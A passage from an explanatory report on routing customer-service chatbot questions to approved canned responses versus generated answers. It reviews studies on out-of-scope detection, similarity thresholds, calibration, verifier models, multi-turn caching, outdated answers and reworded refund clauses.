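Customers also ask about things that no canned response covers, even approximately. A standard intent classifier handles these questions badly because it has to pick one of the intents it was trained on. Designers can add a confidence threshold or an "out-of-scope" category, but nobody can collect training examples of everything customers might ask.

In 2019, Stefan Larson and colleagues published CLINC150 to test this weakness. It has 150 intents, such as checking a bank balance, along with questions that match none of them. A commonly used version of the test has 4,500 in-scope questions and 1,000 out-of-scope ones, according to *Agentic Clustering* (2026).

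In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) used it to compare RoBERTa, an older language model they trained on the intents, with Claude Haiku 4.5, which received only a list of intent names and instructions. The two models had almost the same overall accuracy (89.1% for RoBERTa and 88.5% for Claude) but made different mistakes.

| | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
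| In-scope questions given the right intent | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| Out-of-scope questions recognised | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| Out-of-scope questions given an intent anyway | 41.9% | 14.4% |

If each intent had a canned response, RoBERTa would send one to 419 of the 1,000 customers who asked out-of-scope questions, and Claude to 144. Some customers with in-scope questions would also get the wrong response. The published scores imply that RoBERTa would send about 590 wrong responses in total and Claude about 470. Claude would also wrongly reject about 160 in-scope questions, compared with about 10 for RoBERTa. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference because it counts false rejects and false accepts equally. In a hybrid system, a false reject only sends the question to RAG, so Claude's pattern of mistakes is probably safer.

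Claude is also much slower than RoBERTa, typically taking 981 milliseconds to identify an intent, compared with 2.4. Oracle's prototype wrote a whole RAG answer in about 380 milliseconds, so a company that used Claude to identify intents would lose the speed advantage of canned responses.

Real customers' messages seem harder to classify than those in CLINC150. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, labelled 6,492 messages from a dialogue system in daily use. They had a classifier propose three intents for each message, then had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, choose one or mark the message as out of scope.

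Without further training, the language model recognised 40% of the out-of-scope messages. The researchers then trained it on ordinary messages, sometimes giving it three wrong intents to choose from, with "out of scope" as the correct answer. After this training, it recognised 70% of the out-of-scope messages but still matched the other 30% to an intent. About half of the messages it marked as out of scope belonged to one of the intents.

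Zaera and colleagues also tested their method on messages to three live chatbots. It wrongly accepted 16% of out-of-scope messages to a mattress shop, 26% to a seller of fitness supplements and 25% to a gaming company. About 68% of the gaming company's test messages were out of scope, so these errors alone affected about 17% of all its test messages (0.68 × 25%). An earlier method wrongly accepted only 5% of the gaming company's out-of-scope messages, but it correctly identified just 41% of the in-scope ones.

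### Messages that depend on earlier ones

In a longer chat, a customer might write "Yes, that's right" or "What if I've already opened it?", and the correct reply depends on what came before. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *ContextCache* that systems that match each message separately can reuse the wrong answer when similar messages appear in different conversations.

In *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving*, Atalar, Beyene and colleagues (2026) looked for identical messages in different conversations and had a language model judge whether the reply from one conversation would be acceptable in the other. It was acceptable only 45% of the time in conversations about booking cinema tickets and 22% of the time in maths tutoring. Even the strictest similarity threshold would accept these replies, because identical messages have a similarity of 1.

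The obvious remedy is to compare the chat histories as well. Atalar and colleagues combined the two comparisons in a way that amounts to

similarity = 0.7 × similarity of messages + 0.3 × similarity of histories

Suppose two customers are booking different films and both write "Yes, that's right". Their histories are much alike apart from the film, cinema and time, with a similarity of, say, 0.8. The identical messages contribute 0.7 to the score and the histories contribute 0.24, for a total of 0.94. That would pass many thresholds, but the stored reply would confirm the wrong film.

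The researchers tested this combined similarity by taking follow-up messages from five kinds of conversation and finding the closest match to each in another conversation. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen acceptable match scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. The scores ranged from 0.62 for customer service to 0.74. When 80% of the reused replies had to be acceptable, similarity could answer almost none of the customer-service follow-ups.

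This test is harsher than a test of canned responses would be. The stored replies came from ordinary conversations and often contained details about one customer, whereas staff write canned responses to suit many people. Still, a canned response can also be wrong if the customer's "it" refers to something other than what the response is about. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, now an old model.

The researchers then ran several complete systems, each with room for 1,000 stored replies, on the ticket-booking conversations. The results again depended heavily on the choice of error measure.

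| What the system compares | Wrong share of stored replies sent | Wrong replies as a share of all messages |
|---|---|---|
| Latest message only | 71% | 2.0% |
| Latest message, then recent customer messages (ContextCache) | 38% | 9.5% |
| Recent messages as a single text | 18% | 3.6% |
| Estimated risk that a stored reply is wrong (Atalar and colleagues' method) | 25% | 8.2% |

The system that used only the latest message had the lowest error rate as a share of all messages, but only because it rarely sent a stored reply. Of the stored replies it did send, 71% were wrong. Atalar and colleagues' method wasn't the most accurate. They designed it to minimise the combined cost of generating replies and sending wrong ones, and it made more errors in exchange for larger savings. A company that uses canned responses to prevent false answers would need to give errors much more weight in that calculation.

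Using the chat history can also make a bot repeat itself. The history changes little from one message to the next, so the closest match may be something the bot has just sent. When ContextCache had room for only 100 replies, 91% of the replies it reused came from the same conversation, and only 40% of all reused replies were acceptable. The Oracle chats that stayed on billing after the customer had changed the subject may have gone wrong in a similar way.

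Atalar and colleagues replayed recorded conversations, so a wrong reply couldn't change what the customer wrote next. In a live chat, the wrong reply would become part of the history that the system uses to interpret the next message, so one false accept could lead to another.

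## Can a better threshold or a second check catch wrong matches?

A stored answer that might not fit can still be the better choice, because the generated answer might also be wrong. Let p be the chance that the stored answer fits the customer's question, and g the chance that the generator would get the question wrong. Sending the stored answer has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × cost of a wrong stored answer < g × cost of a wrong generated answer

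which is the same as

p > 1 − g × (cost of a wrong generated answer / cost of a wrong stored answer)

Oracle's plain RAG system got 9% of its test questions wrong. With g = 0.09, p has to be above 0.91 if wrong stored and generated answers are equally harmful. If a wrong generated answer is three times as harmful as a wrong stored one, p only has to be above 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. If a wrong stored answer is three times as harmful, p has to be above 0.97.

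Either a wrong match or an invented answer can do more harm, depending on how easily the customer can spot it. A customer who asks about a repair and gets a paragraph about refund times will probably notice and ask again, whereas an invented promise of a refund looks like a proper answer. But a wrong match can also look like a proper answer, as when a customer asks how to pause a subscription and gets the steps for cancelling it.

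The value of g should be estimated from similar questions, not from the average across all questions. If the imaginary shop's RAG bot gets 2% of questions about opening hours wrong, a canned response needs more than a 98% chance of fitting to do better, assuming both kinds of error are equally harmful. For questions about faulty goods, where the bot gets 30% wrong, it needs more than 70%. The rule leaves out the time and computing that a stored answer saves and assumes that a stored answer is true whenever it fits.

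### Why a similarity of 0.85 isn't an 85% chance

Routers have a similarity score, not p, and the same score can mean very different things with different embedding models. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) compares two models on three collections of questions. Two questions picked at random had an average similarity of about 0 with MiniLM and between 0.69 and 0.76 with gte-base. The two models were equally strict when the threshold was 0.55 for MiniLM and 0.85 for gte-base. At those thresholds, about half of all questions had a match that passed.

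A company can estimate p by calibration, which means checking how often matches with a given score were right. Suppose the shop's staff read 200 past matches that scored between 0.84 and 0.86 and find that the stored answer was right in 140. A new match in that range then has a p of about 0.70, which is too low under any of the three cost assumptions above.

Checking every range separately takes a lot of reading, so it is common to fit a curve to all the checked matches at once:

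p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − t)))

Here s is the similarity, t is the similarity at which a stored answer has an even chance of fitting, and γ (gamma) sets how steeply the curve rises. If t is 0.85 and γ is 40, p, the probability that the answer fits, reaches 0.73 at a similarity of about 0.875 and 0.91 at about 0.908. The shop can choose its threshold based on what its mistakes cost.

Calibrating a score doesn't make it any better at separating good matches from bad ones. For example, if 70% of the shop's matches fit and a score gives every match 0.70, the score is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which matches to send. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) therefore separately measures how many stored answers a system can send at a given level of accuracy, and notes that a score can do well on this measure even if it is badly calibrated.

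### What a fixed threshold achieves

In a July 2026 study, revised up to the end of November, Xin and Abouelseoud replayed 60,000 chatbot prompts and 150,000 web searches from two public benchmarks. The store started empty. For each question, the software looked for the most similar earlier one, then added the new question to the store. A reused answer counted as correct if the benchmark's labels put the two questions in the same group. Nobody had approved the stored answers, so the study tests only the matching.

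| Threshold | Chatbot prompts: answered from store | Chatbot prompts: wrong | Web searches: answered from store | Web searches: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

All of these are shares of all questions. Subtracting one row from another shows how often the matches in each range fitted, which is a rough estimate of p:

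| Similarity | Chatbot prompts | Web searches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 93% | 87% |
| 0.97 to 0.99 | 93% | 81% |
| 0.80 to 0.97 | 77% | 48% |

If wrong matches and generated errors cost the same, p must exceed 0.91. A company with traffic like the chatbot prompts should then send matches scoring above 0.97, and one with traffic like the web searches should send none. If generated errors cost three times as much as wrong matches, the first company should send all matches scoring above 0.80, and the second should send all those above 0.97.

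Among the chatbot prompts, matches with a similarity above 0.99 were no better than those just below it. This figure looks wrong, because two questions that similar should be nearly identical.

### The benchmark labels were often mistaken

Bad labels seem to be the reason. Xin and Abouelseoud had one person read 99 matches with a similarity of at least 0.97, without seeing the benchmark's labels. The sample included 75 matches that were labelled wrong in the benchmark but that a language model classified as the same question. The reader judged that 66 of those 75 answers could be reused unchanged. One supposed error paired "citi double cash credit card login" with "citi double cash login credit card".

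From this the researchers estimate that, of the matches above 0.97 counted as errors, 82% were acceptable among the chatbot prompts and 88% among the web searches. At a threshold of 0.97, correcting for this lowers the error rate on chatbot prompts from 5.2% of all questions to 0.95%, and would lower the rate on web searches from 4.7% to about 0.6%. About 98% or 99% of the matches above 0.97 are then acceptable on both benchmarks, so the company with the web searches should send them after all, even at equal costs.

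Below 0.97, the labels were wrong in both directions. In a separate sample, 40% of the web-search matches marked wrong were reusable, and 12% of those marked correct were not. Each figure comes from only 25 matches. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* reports that human reviewers were stricter than the web-search labels. This is compatible with the sample above because those reviewers read answers that caches had sent under tight error limits. The benchmark had probably marked most of those answers correct, so the reviewers would mainly find labels that were too lenient.

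A company that calibrates its own router may also set the threshold much too high or too low if its staff check only whether two questions have the same intent, and not whether the stored answer would satisfy the customer.

### A separate threshold for each stored question

Some stored questions have close neighbours with different answers and others don't, so a single threshold is a compromise. In *vCache*, Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025) fit a separate curve of the kind shown above to each stored question. The operator sets a maximum error rate, δ (delta), and they prove that the system stays within it under certain assumptions.

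The proof rests on sometimes ignoring a good match. Suppose the system generates an answer with probability e, and otherwise sends the stored one. If generated answers are always right, the chance of a correct reply is e + (1 − e)p. For this to be at least 1 − δ,

e ≥ 1 − δ / (1 − p)

If the limit is 1% and p is 0.95, e is 1 − 0.01/0.05 = 0.8. The system then generates an answer for 80% of customers and sends the stored answer to the other 20%. Since 5% of those stored answers are wrong, 1% of all customers get a wrong reply. If p is 0.99, the system can send the stored answer every time. Because p is only an estimate, the system uses a lower value when it has few examples.

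The guarantee holds only if new questions come from the same mix as the old ones and the curve has the right shape. It also counts a stored answer as correct if it agrees with what the language model would write now, even if the model is wrong. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a cache of this type on tasks where the model was right only 8% to 38% of the time, and 62% to 92% of the reused answers were wrong.

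For canned responses, the generated answer should be checked against the approved text, but vCache does the reverse. If the shop's approved text says that it only exchanges sale boots and the model writes that it refunds them, vCache would record the approved text as wrong. The shop would need people, or at least a checker that knows the policy, to supply the labels. It would also have to accept that customers with the same question get approved or generated wording at random. The decision rule differs because it accounts for the generator's mistakes. With g at 9%, p at 0.95 and equal costs, it always sends the stored answer.

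vCache was also extremely cautious when Xin and Abouelseoud reproduced it. With a limit of 1%, it answered 1.2% of chatbot prompts and 0.8% of web searches from the store, with error rates of 0.02% and 0.12%. Even with a limit of 7%, it answered fewer than 4% on either benchmark. A stored question needs four labelled matches before vCache will use it, and most never got that many.

The figures may be low partly because of how vCache was reproduced. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* includes another version of vCache, which answered 16.4% of chatbot prompts and 3.5% of web searches at the same 1% limit. Schroeder and colleagues' published procedure adds a new question to the store only if the existing answer was wrong. Xin and Abouelseoud's test harness adds every question, which spreads the evidence over many near-duplicates.

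A shop with canned responses would collect evidence much more easily. If it has 200 responses and 4,000 messages a month closely match one of them, each response gets an average of 20 matches a month. Popular responses would pass four matches within days, though a rarely used one might take a year.

The researchers behind the second version of vCache propose a method called Surplus, which pools the evidence from different wordings of the same question. It also keeps checking itself. For a random share φ (phi) of the questions it could answer from the store, it generates an answer anyway and compares the two. If A of the stored answers it checks turn out to be wrong, the estimated number of wrong answers that customers received is

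A × (1 − φ) / φ

For example, if a company checks 5% of its matches and finds 3 wrong, customers have probably received about 57 wrong answers (3 × 0.95/0.05). This estimate is right on average even if the mix of questions changes, as long as the company chooses which matches to check at random. Staff could do the checking instead of a model.

Surplus kept its error rate within all three limits on all five test streams. With the limit set at 1%, it answered 25.5% of chatbot prompts from the store. A threshold calibrated once, on the first tenth of a stream, did badly when the remaining questions were of different kinds. In one such test, its error rate ended at more than 11 times the limit.

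### A second model that reads the answer

Even a well-chosen threshold still relies on the similarity score. A verifier checks whether the stored answer actually answers the customer's question. Xin and Abouelseoud used one only in a grey zone of similarities from 0.80 up to 0.97. Their system sends the stored answer unchecked above that range and generates a new one below it.

The researchers first tested a perfect verifier, which approved exactly the matches that the benchmark marked as correct. Among the chatbot prompts, 26.9% had a match in the grey zone, and 77% of those matches were correct. They report that the verifier raised the hit rate by 20.6 points for chatbot prompts and 27.9 points for web searches, without adding errors. It can't remove wrong matches that score above 0.97, because it doesn't check them.

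The real verifier was a small model that other developers had trained to rank web pages. The researchers chose its pass mark on the earlier half of the grey-zone matches and tested it on the later half. They compared its hit rate with that of a fixed threshold that made the same number of errors. Matching the number of errors makes the comparison fair, because any system can raise its hit rate by accepting more of them.

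| Verifier | Chatbot prompts | Web searches |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | +20.6 points | +27.9 points |
| Off the shelf | +0.9 to +3.1 | −1.7 to 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned, best setting | +6.9 | +2.3 |

(The perfect verifier's gains come from the whole of each benchmark, so they aren't exactly comparable with the others.)

On web searches, the off-the-shelf model was worse than having no verifier. Among the 5% of grey-zone matches it rated highest, 67.5% were correct, compared with 73.2% of the top 5% by similarity alone. Off-the-shelf models with more layers or different training data were hardly any better.

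Fine-tuning the same small model on each benchmark's own grey-zone matches helped much more, raising AUC from 0.72 to 0.88 on chatbot prompts and from 0.60 to 0.71 on web searches. AUC measures how often a good match scores higher than a bad one. If two good matches score 0.9 and 0.7, and two bad ones score 0.8 and 0.3, the good match scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Adding 0.05 to every score would leave the AUC unchanged, so it measures how well a verifier ranks matches but can't be used to set the pass mark.

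Fine-tuning used 11,000 labelled matches for the chatbot prompts and 60,000 for the web searches. Smaller sets also helped, but on web searches, training on 500 or fewer made the model worse. Fine-tuning still helped when up to about 30% of the training labels were reversed at random. Customers' thumbs up and thumbs down would be riskier training labels, because their errors aren't random and the verifier could learn to approve false answers that customers like.

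Another option is to check the second-closest match when the verifier rejects the closest. This raised the hit rate on chatbot prompts by 0.8 points on average with no significant rise in errors. On web searches, the hit rate rose by 1.2 points, but errors rose significantly at 19 of 36 settings. Checking a second match makes it more likely that a weak verifier will approve a wrong answer.

The check takes about 33 milliseconds. Many messages fall outside the grey zone and skip it, so it adds only 9 to 19 milliseconds per message on average.

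Chengyou Xin, the first author, runs a commercial service that sells this kind of verification, and the researchers measured some of the delays on it. That warrants some extra caution about the favourable results, though the study also reports plenty that would not help sales. For example, the researchers withdrew one of their best findings, that sending matches between 0.97 and 0.99 to the verifier greatly improved results on chatbot prompts. The verifier had gained credit for rejecting matches that the benchmark wrongly marked as errors. With corrected labels, checking matches in that range lowered the hit rate by 1.2 points.

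### Two companies' support messages

Xin and Abouelseoud also tried fine-tuning the verifier on real support messages that customers sent to Amazon and the telecoms company Comcast on Twitter between 2014 and 2017. The messages had no labels, so the researchers treated two questions as the same if the company had sent nearly the same reply to both. They trained on earlier messages and tested on later ones.

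| | AmazonHelp | comcastcares |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable share of grey-zone matches, training | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Reusable share of grey-zone matches, test | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| AUC before fine-tuning | 0.666 | 0.864 |
| AUC after fine-tuning | 0.722 | 0.678 |

Fine-tuning improved results on Amazon's messages but made them much worse on Comcast's. The researchers attribute the decline to a fivefold rise in the share of reusable answers between Comcast's training and test periods.

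That can't be the whole explanation. AUC measures how often a good match scores higher than a bad one, so it shouldn't fall just because good matches become more common. The matches themselves probably changed too, and the researchers suggest that Comcast's replies may have become more standardised. The verifier also had very little to learn from, since only about 26 of the 2,579 training matches (1.0%) were reusable. Amazon's test set contained only about 19 reusable matches, so the improvement from 0.666 to 0.722 could easily be chance.

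A change in the reusable share directly upsets calibration. If good matches rise from 1.0% to 5.2% of the total and otherwise look the same as before, the odds that a given match fits rise by a factor of about 5.4, and the old curve's estimates are too low. A fall of the same size is more dangerous, because a match with an estimated 0.91 chance of fitting on the old curve would really have a 0.65 chance.

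A company can watch for this with the labels it already collects. The researchers split each company's later messages into eight parts and compared the reusable share in each part with the share in the training period. This test raised an alarm on the fifth part of Comcast's messages and never on Amazon's. They tried it only on these two companies' messages, after the fact.

Reusable answers were so rare that few grey-zone matches would be worth sending, whatever the verifier's AUC. But support staff often add names and order details to their replies, so the researchers' method may have missed many questions that one canned response could have answered.

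### Checking matches in the background

*Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Krites, an Apple design that checks doubtful matches without making the customer wait. Krites has one store of vetted answers, which people or a stronger model prepared in advance, and another of answers the chatbot generated for earlier customers.

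Suppose the shop has a vetted answer to "Can I return an opened item?" and a customer writes, "I took it out of the box, is it too late to send it back?" If the similarity between the two questions is below the threshold, the system looks for a close match among the generated answers and writes a new answer if it finds none. Meanwhile, a language model judges whether the vetted answer would have answered the customer's question. If it approves, the system saves the vetted answer under the customer's wording in the second store. The next person who writes something similar gets the vetted answer.

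The first customer doesn't benefit, but the system learns from what customers actually write, while other designs rely on a model's guesses about wording. The judge also does not need to be fast. A company could have staff approve these matches instead, which would suit answers about refunds or safety better than leaving them to a model.

Singh and colleagues simulated Krites on the same two benchmarks, using the first fifth of the questions to build the vetted store, though nobody had vetted those answers. The share of the remaining questions that got a vetted answer rose from 8.2% to 19.4% for chatbot prompts, and from 2.2% to 8.6% for web searches. The total share answered from the two stores stayed the same, so Krites improved the quality of the answers without reducing the number of calls to the generator.

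The simulation assumed a perfect judge, which approved a match whenever the benchmark's labels did. It also set no minimum similarity, so the judge checked nearly every question that lacked a direct vetted match, and over 90% of questions lacked one. A company would probably set a minimum to save money and lose some of the gain. Even a perfect judge doesn't check matches above the threshold. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* reports that Krites with a perfect judge stayed within the error limit in only 6 of 15 combinations of stream and error limit.

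With a real judge, a false approval would affect everyone who later used similar wording, until the entry expired. Singh and colleagues argue that the extra errors can't exceed ε × p_prom, where ε (epsilon) is the judge's false-approve rate on the matches it checks and p_prom is the share of traffic that gets a promoted answer. This limit holds only if ε is the share of *approved* matches that are wrong. Suppose the judge checks 1,000 matches, of which 100 are good. It approves all 100, along with 1% of the 900 bad ones, so 9 of its 109 approvals, or 8.3%, are wrong. If promoted answers make up 11.2% of traffic, as they did for chatbot prompts, the extra error rate is about 0.9%, not the 0.1% you would get by using 1% for ε. It would be higher if customers used the wrongly promoted wordings more often than the others.

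### Why one judge looks excellent and another poor

To see whether a good judge was realistic, Singh and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5's decisions with people's on 100 matches from below the threshold. They agreed on 99. By contrast, GPT-5 accepted 61% of the bad matches in Hong and colleagues' near-miss test. Age and answer format are unlikely to explain so large a gap, since the models are fairly close in age and both had to answer in one word.

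The choice of matches probably explains most of the difference. Hong and colleagues wrote near misses on purpose. Apple's simulation counted everything below the threshold as grey zone, and if the 100 matches came from that whole range, many may have paired plainly unrelated questions. A judge that accepts most near misses can still score almost perfectly on such a set.

A third result fits this explanation. Xin and Abouelseoud took only matches with similarities between 0.80 and 0.97, half of them marked correct and half wrong. Many of these matches don't have a clear right answer. A language model agreed with their human reader on 71% of yes-or-no decisions, but agreement fell to 53% when there was a third option for answers that were partly reusable.

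The instructions also differed. Apple's judge had a list of things to compare, including names, places, times and quantities. Hong and colleagues told theirs to decide whether the stored answer fully resolved the question. Their prompt, which they had tuned automatically, doesn't mention any particular detail to look for. On their more realistic insurance questions, a single model was right 78% of the time, compared with 83% for a plain similarity threshold, though these were small models.

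With only 100 matches, the true agreement rate could also be as low as about 95%, even though 99 agreed. Before relying on a judge, a company should test it on pairs from its own canned responses, such as pausing and cancelling, and count false approvals separately from false rejections.

### Rules for dates, direction and names

Ordinary code can easily check some differences that embeddings blur. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (Rathore, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at PayPal that answers staff's questions about business data. Questions about the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 often had an embedding similarity above 0.95, as did questions about growth and decline.

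One system uses a list of more than 150 synonyms to convert different names for the same thing into one, then uses similarity only as a first filter. Next, it checks whether the new question and the stored one match in their entities (such as the measure, region and period), what the person wants (a single figure, a comparison or a trend), and the direction (growth or decline). It also checks whether the stored answer is recent enough. If any check fails, the system works out a new answer.

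In a test with 200 questions, the system reused 47 of the 54 stored answers it should have accepted and none of the 146 it should have rejected. The seven good matches it missed fell below the similarity filter, so the rules didn't reject any good matches. All 146 bad matches passed the filter, so a cache using similarity alone at that threshold would have sent them all. The checks added about 20 milliseconds.

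The researchers acknowledge that they wrote the test around the kinds of mistake their rules look for. The 146 bad matches also grew out of just 38 hand-written questions, so they are less varied than 146 separately written ones would be. PayPal's analysts have a fixed vocabulary of measures, regions and quarters, but customers write things like "the boots from my sister's birthday", which refers to a date that a synonym list won't find.

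Xin and Abouelseoud tested a cruder rule, which did less well. It extracted the main verb from each question and rejected matches whose verbs differed. The rule would separate "pause" from "cancel", but it can't separate converting audio to video from converting video to audio, and it would reject a correct match when a customer writes "send back" and the stored question uses "return". The software could find a verb in both questions for only 27% of grey-zone web-search matches. Among chatbot prompts, the verifier's AUC was 0.86 on all the matches with verbs and 0.77 on those with the same verb. The researchers count this drop against the rule, but it shows only that the remaining matches were harder, as they should be if the rule has removed the easy mistakes. To judge the rule, they would have needed to compare the whole system's errors with and without it.

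Rejecting a match can also lead to errors, which PayPal's design principle doesn't account for. Rathore and colleagues treat a missed match as harmless because the system can work out the answer again. In a customer-service hybrid, the new answer comes from a generator that makes mistakes. If 9% of its answers were wrong, sending it the 146 bad matches and the 7 rejected good ones would produce about 14 errors, far fewer than 146. But each further rule that mostly rejects good matches would add errors.

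The shop could write such rules when staff approve a canned response, since they are already thinking about where it applies. The response about opened items might require that the item was bought within 30 days, is unused, and isn't socks or underwear. A question about a coat bought last year would fail the first condition. But if a customer asks, "Can I return something I've opened?" without mentioning that it's a pair of socks, the question would pass all three, so the approved text still has to state the exception.

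## What happens when the approved answer is outdated, wrong or reworded?

A router can match every question to the right canned response and still send false information, because prices, rules and products can change after a response is approved. If the imaginary shop approves "You can return an opened item within 30 days if you haven't used it" in March, then cuts the period to 14 days in June, the system will keep sending the old answer because customers' questions still match the stored one. A customer who relies on that answer and brings boots back on day 20 will be refused a return.

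Staff have probably updated the returns page by then, so a RAG bot that reads the page would give the new return period. The hybrid's canned response is a separate copy of the rule, and editing the page doesn't change it. Adding canned responses can therefore make a chatbot less accurate than RAG alone for a while after each policy change.

### Reusing answers after the documents change

*Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shah, 2026) tested a system that keeps reusing stored answers after the documents behind them change. A small language model, Qwen2.5 7B, wrote the stored answers, and nobody approved them. The questions came from HotpotQA, a public collection in which most questions need facts from more than one document. In the main test, software altered the numbers in the relevant documents and then repeated earlier questions.

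A system that relied on similarity alone answered 62.0% of the 200 queries with stored answers, and 35.0% of all queries got a wrong stored answer. Shah's system, GroundedCache, checks each stored answer against the current documents before sending it. It sent no wrong stored answers, but it used a stored answer for only one of the 200 queries (0.5%).

The 35.0% looks like a measure of how much damage outdated answers do, but the same system also made many errors when the documents hadn't changed:

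| What the software did | Answered from store | Wrong stored answers, as a share of all queries | Wrong share of stored answers sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated a question, documents unchanged | 41% | 15.5% | 37% |
| Reworded a question, documents unchanged | 40% | 22.0% | 56% |
| Repeated a question, numbers in documents changed | 62% | 35.0% | 56% |

When the software repeated a question exactly and didn't change the documents, 37% of the reused answers were still wrong, presumably because the model had got them wrong the first time. If the same share of answers in the main test were wrong from the start, they would account for about 23 of the 35 percentage points (0.62 × 37%), leaving about 12 for the changed documents. This split is rough because the tests may have used different questions. Many HotpotQA answers are also names, and changing a number wouldn't make those wrong.

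The scoring also has a problem. Another test used questions that resembled earlier ones but needed different documents. The similarity-only system answered 62% of these from the store. Most of those answers should have been marked wrong, but Shah's scoring marked none, perhaps because the questions had no reference answers.

A shop with canned responses should expect a figure well below 35%, because people who know the policy should make far fewer mistakes when writing answers than a small language model. But their text goes out of date just as easily, and how many customers get an outdated answer depends on how often the rules change and how quickly someone updates the text.

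### How GroundedCache decides whether to reuse an answer

GroundedCache reuses an answer only if it passes four checks. The new question must be similar enough to the old one, a fresh search must find largely the same passages as before, and those passages must come from the same version of their documents. The last check is for support:

support = content words of the answer that appear in the new passages / all content words of the answer

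By default, the score must be at least 0.6. The calculation ignores very common words and anything shorter than three characters, including the "30" in the shop's answer about opened items. If the new returns page changes only "30" to "14", every word that counts still appears, and the outdated answer gets a perfect score of 1. Counting short numbers wouldn't help much, because one mismatch among eight words would still give 7/8, or about 0.88, which is above the minimum. The version check would catch this change.

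In Shah's tests, though, nearly all the benefit came from the support check. Without it, wrong stored answers rose from 0% to an average of 12.5% of queries across six tests, while removing the version check made no difference. That makes sense if many of the stored answers were wrong from the start, since a version check only detects that a document has changed. The version check would probably matter more for canned responses, which are usually right when someone approves them.

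The 0% also covers only stored answers. The same small model answered the other 199 queries, and Shah's measure leaves out any mistakes it made there. GroundedCache had in effect become a plain RAG system and was hardly faster than having no store, typically taking 1.05 seconds instead of 1.09.

Some of this caution was unnecessary. Reuse fell from 41% to 4% even when the software repeated questions with the documents unchanged. Shah blames a fault in the version check, which reacted to differences in the model's phrasing, and expects a small fix to restore most of the reuse. But the support check probably caused most of the refusals, since removing it cut the response time to 0.74 seconds, while removing the version check barely changed it.

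GroundedCache also did poorly on a second collection, made up of longer conversations. After the documents changed, it reused four answers out of 200, and three of them were wrong.

### Keeping approved answers up to date

Shah's experiment examined an automatic check on model-written answers. Companies can also take simpler steps to maintain canned responses, but the support for those steps comes from reasoning, not from Shah's results.

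Each answer could have an owner who would hear about a change before customers do. In the shop, the person who sets the returns policy should own the answers about returns. Woolworths' birthday script had been running for several years when customers complained about it, and an owner who reread it now and then might have removed it sooner.

An expiry date forces someone to reread the answer. Suppose the shop checks each answer every 90 days and sends the one about opened items to 20 customers a day. If the policy changes at a random time, the old answer stays in use for 45 days on average, and 900 customers receive it. Weekly checks would reduce this to 70 customers. But if the shop has 200 answers and each takes five minutes to check, weekly checks would take almost 17 hours a week, while checks every 90 days would average about 80 minutes a week. It makes sense to check answers about prices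 and refund rules often and those about the company's history rarely. Some answers have an obvious expiry date, such as the last day of a Christmas returns offer.

Linking answers to source documents can shorten the delay without this rereading. The shop could record which paragraph of its policy each answer relies on, and software could compare that paragraph with a saved copy every few minutes. If the paragraph has changed, the software withdraws the answer until the answer's owner approves it again. Because each answer is linked to a paragraph instead of a whole page, a minor correction elsewhere on the page doesn't cause the software to withdraw answers that are still good. For planned changes, staff can approve the new answer in advance and schedule it to go live with the new policy.

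Withdrawing an answer doesn't help if the source is wrong or nobody has updated it. At Who Gives A Crap, a link to the source would have shown the same mistyped price. A company that withdraws an answer also has to remove every copy. Apple's Krites design, for example, saves vetted answers under customers' own wordings in a second store, where an old version could remain.

A rule change can also leave questions linked to the wrong answers. Under the 30-day policy, the shop might have linked "Can I still return this after three weeks?" to an answer that begins "Yes". Changing "30" to "14" in that answer would leave the "Yes" in place, even though it would now be wrong. Whoever edits an answer should therefore reread the questions linked to it.

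Templates avoid some of this work. If the answer contains a field for the number of days and the software fills it from the same record as the returns page, staff only have to change the number once. They still have to rewrite the answer when a condition changes.

### Rewording a refund clause

An accurate, current answer can become false when a language model rewrites it. This can happen in any design that rephrases approved text, including Oracle's blending. Suppose the shop has approved the following clause:

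"If your boots are faulty, we will refund their price once we have inspected them. We do not refund postage."

A customer writes, "The sole has come off my boots. Do I get my money back?" A model rewrites the approved answer in a friendlier tone, "I'm so sorry! Yes, just send them back and we'll refund you in full within five days."

| Approved clause | Reworded reply | What changed |
|---|---|---|
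| If your boots are faulty | Yes | The shop seems to accept that the boots are faulty |
| we will refund their price | we'll refund you in full | The refund may now include postage |
| once we have inspected them | (missing) | The customer no longer knows about the inspection |
| We do not refund postage | (missing) | The exclusion is gone |
| (no deadline) | within five days | The shop has made a new promise |

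Support staff often promise a full refund within a few days, so a model is likely to write something similar after an apology.

Additions and omissions need different checks. Shah's support score checks for words in the answer that don't appear in the source, so it could flag "five". But the reply "We will refund the price of your boots" would get a perfect score, although it leaves out the inspection and the postage. To find missing conditions, a check has to look for each condition of the approved clause in the reply. The shop could list the phrases that must appear and send the original clause instead if any are missing. More simply, it could let the model write a sympathetic opening sentence and then add the approved clause unchanged.

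### What happened when researchers rewrote stored answers

Rewording could also help by turning a slightly wrong match into a useful answer. In *TweakLLM*, Cheema, Aamir and colleagues (2025) propose a system that stores answers from a large model, GPT-4o. If a new question has a similarity of at least 0.7 to a stored one, a much cheaper model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrites the stored answer to suit it. Below 0.7, GPT-4o writes a new answer.

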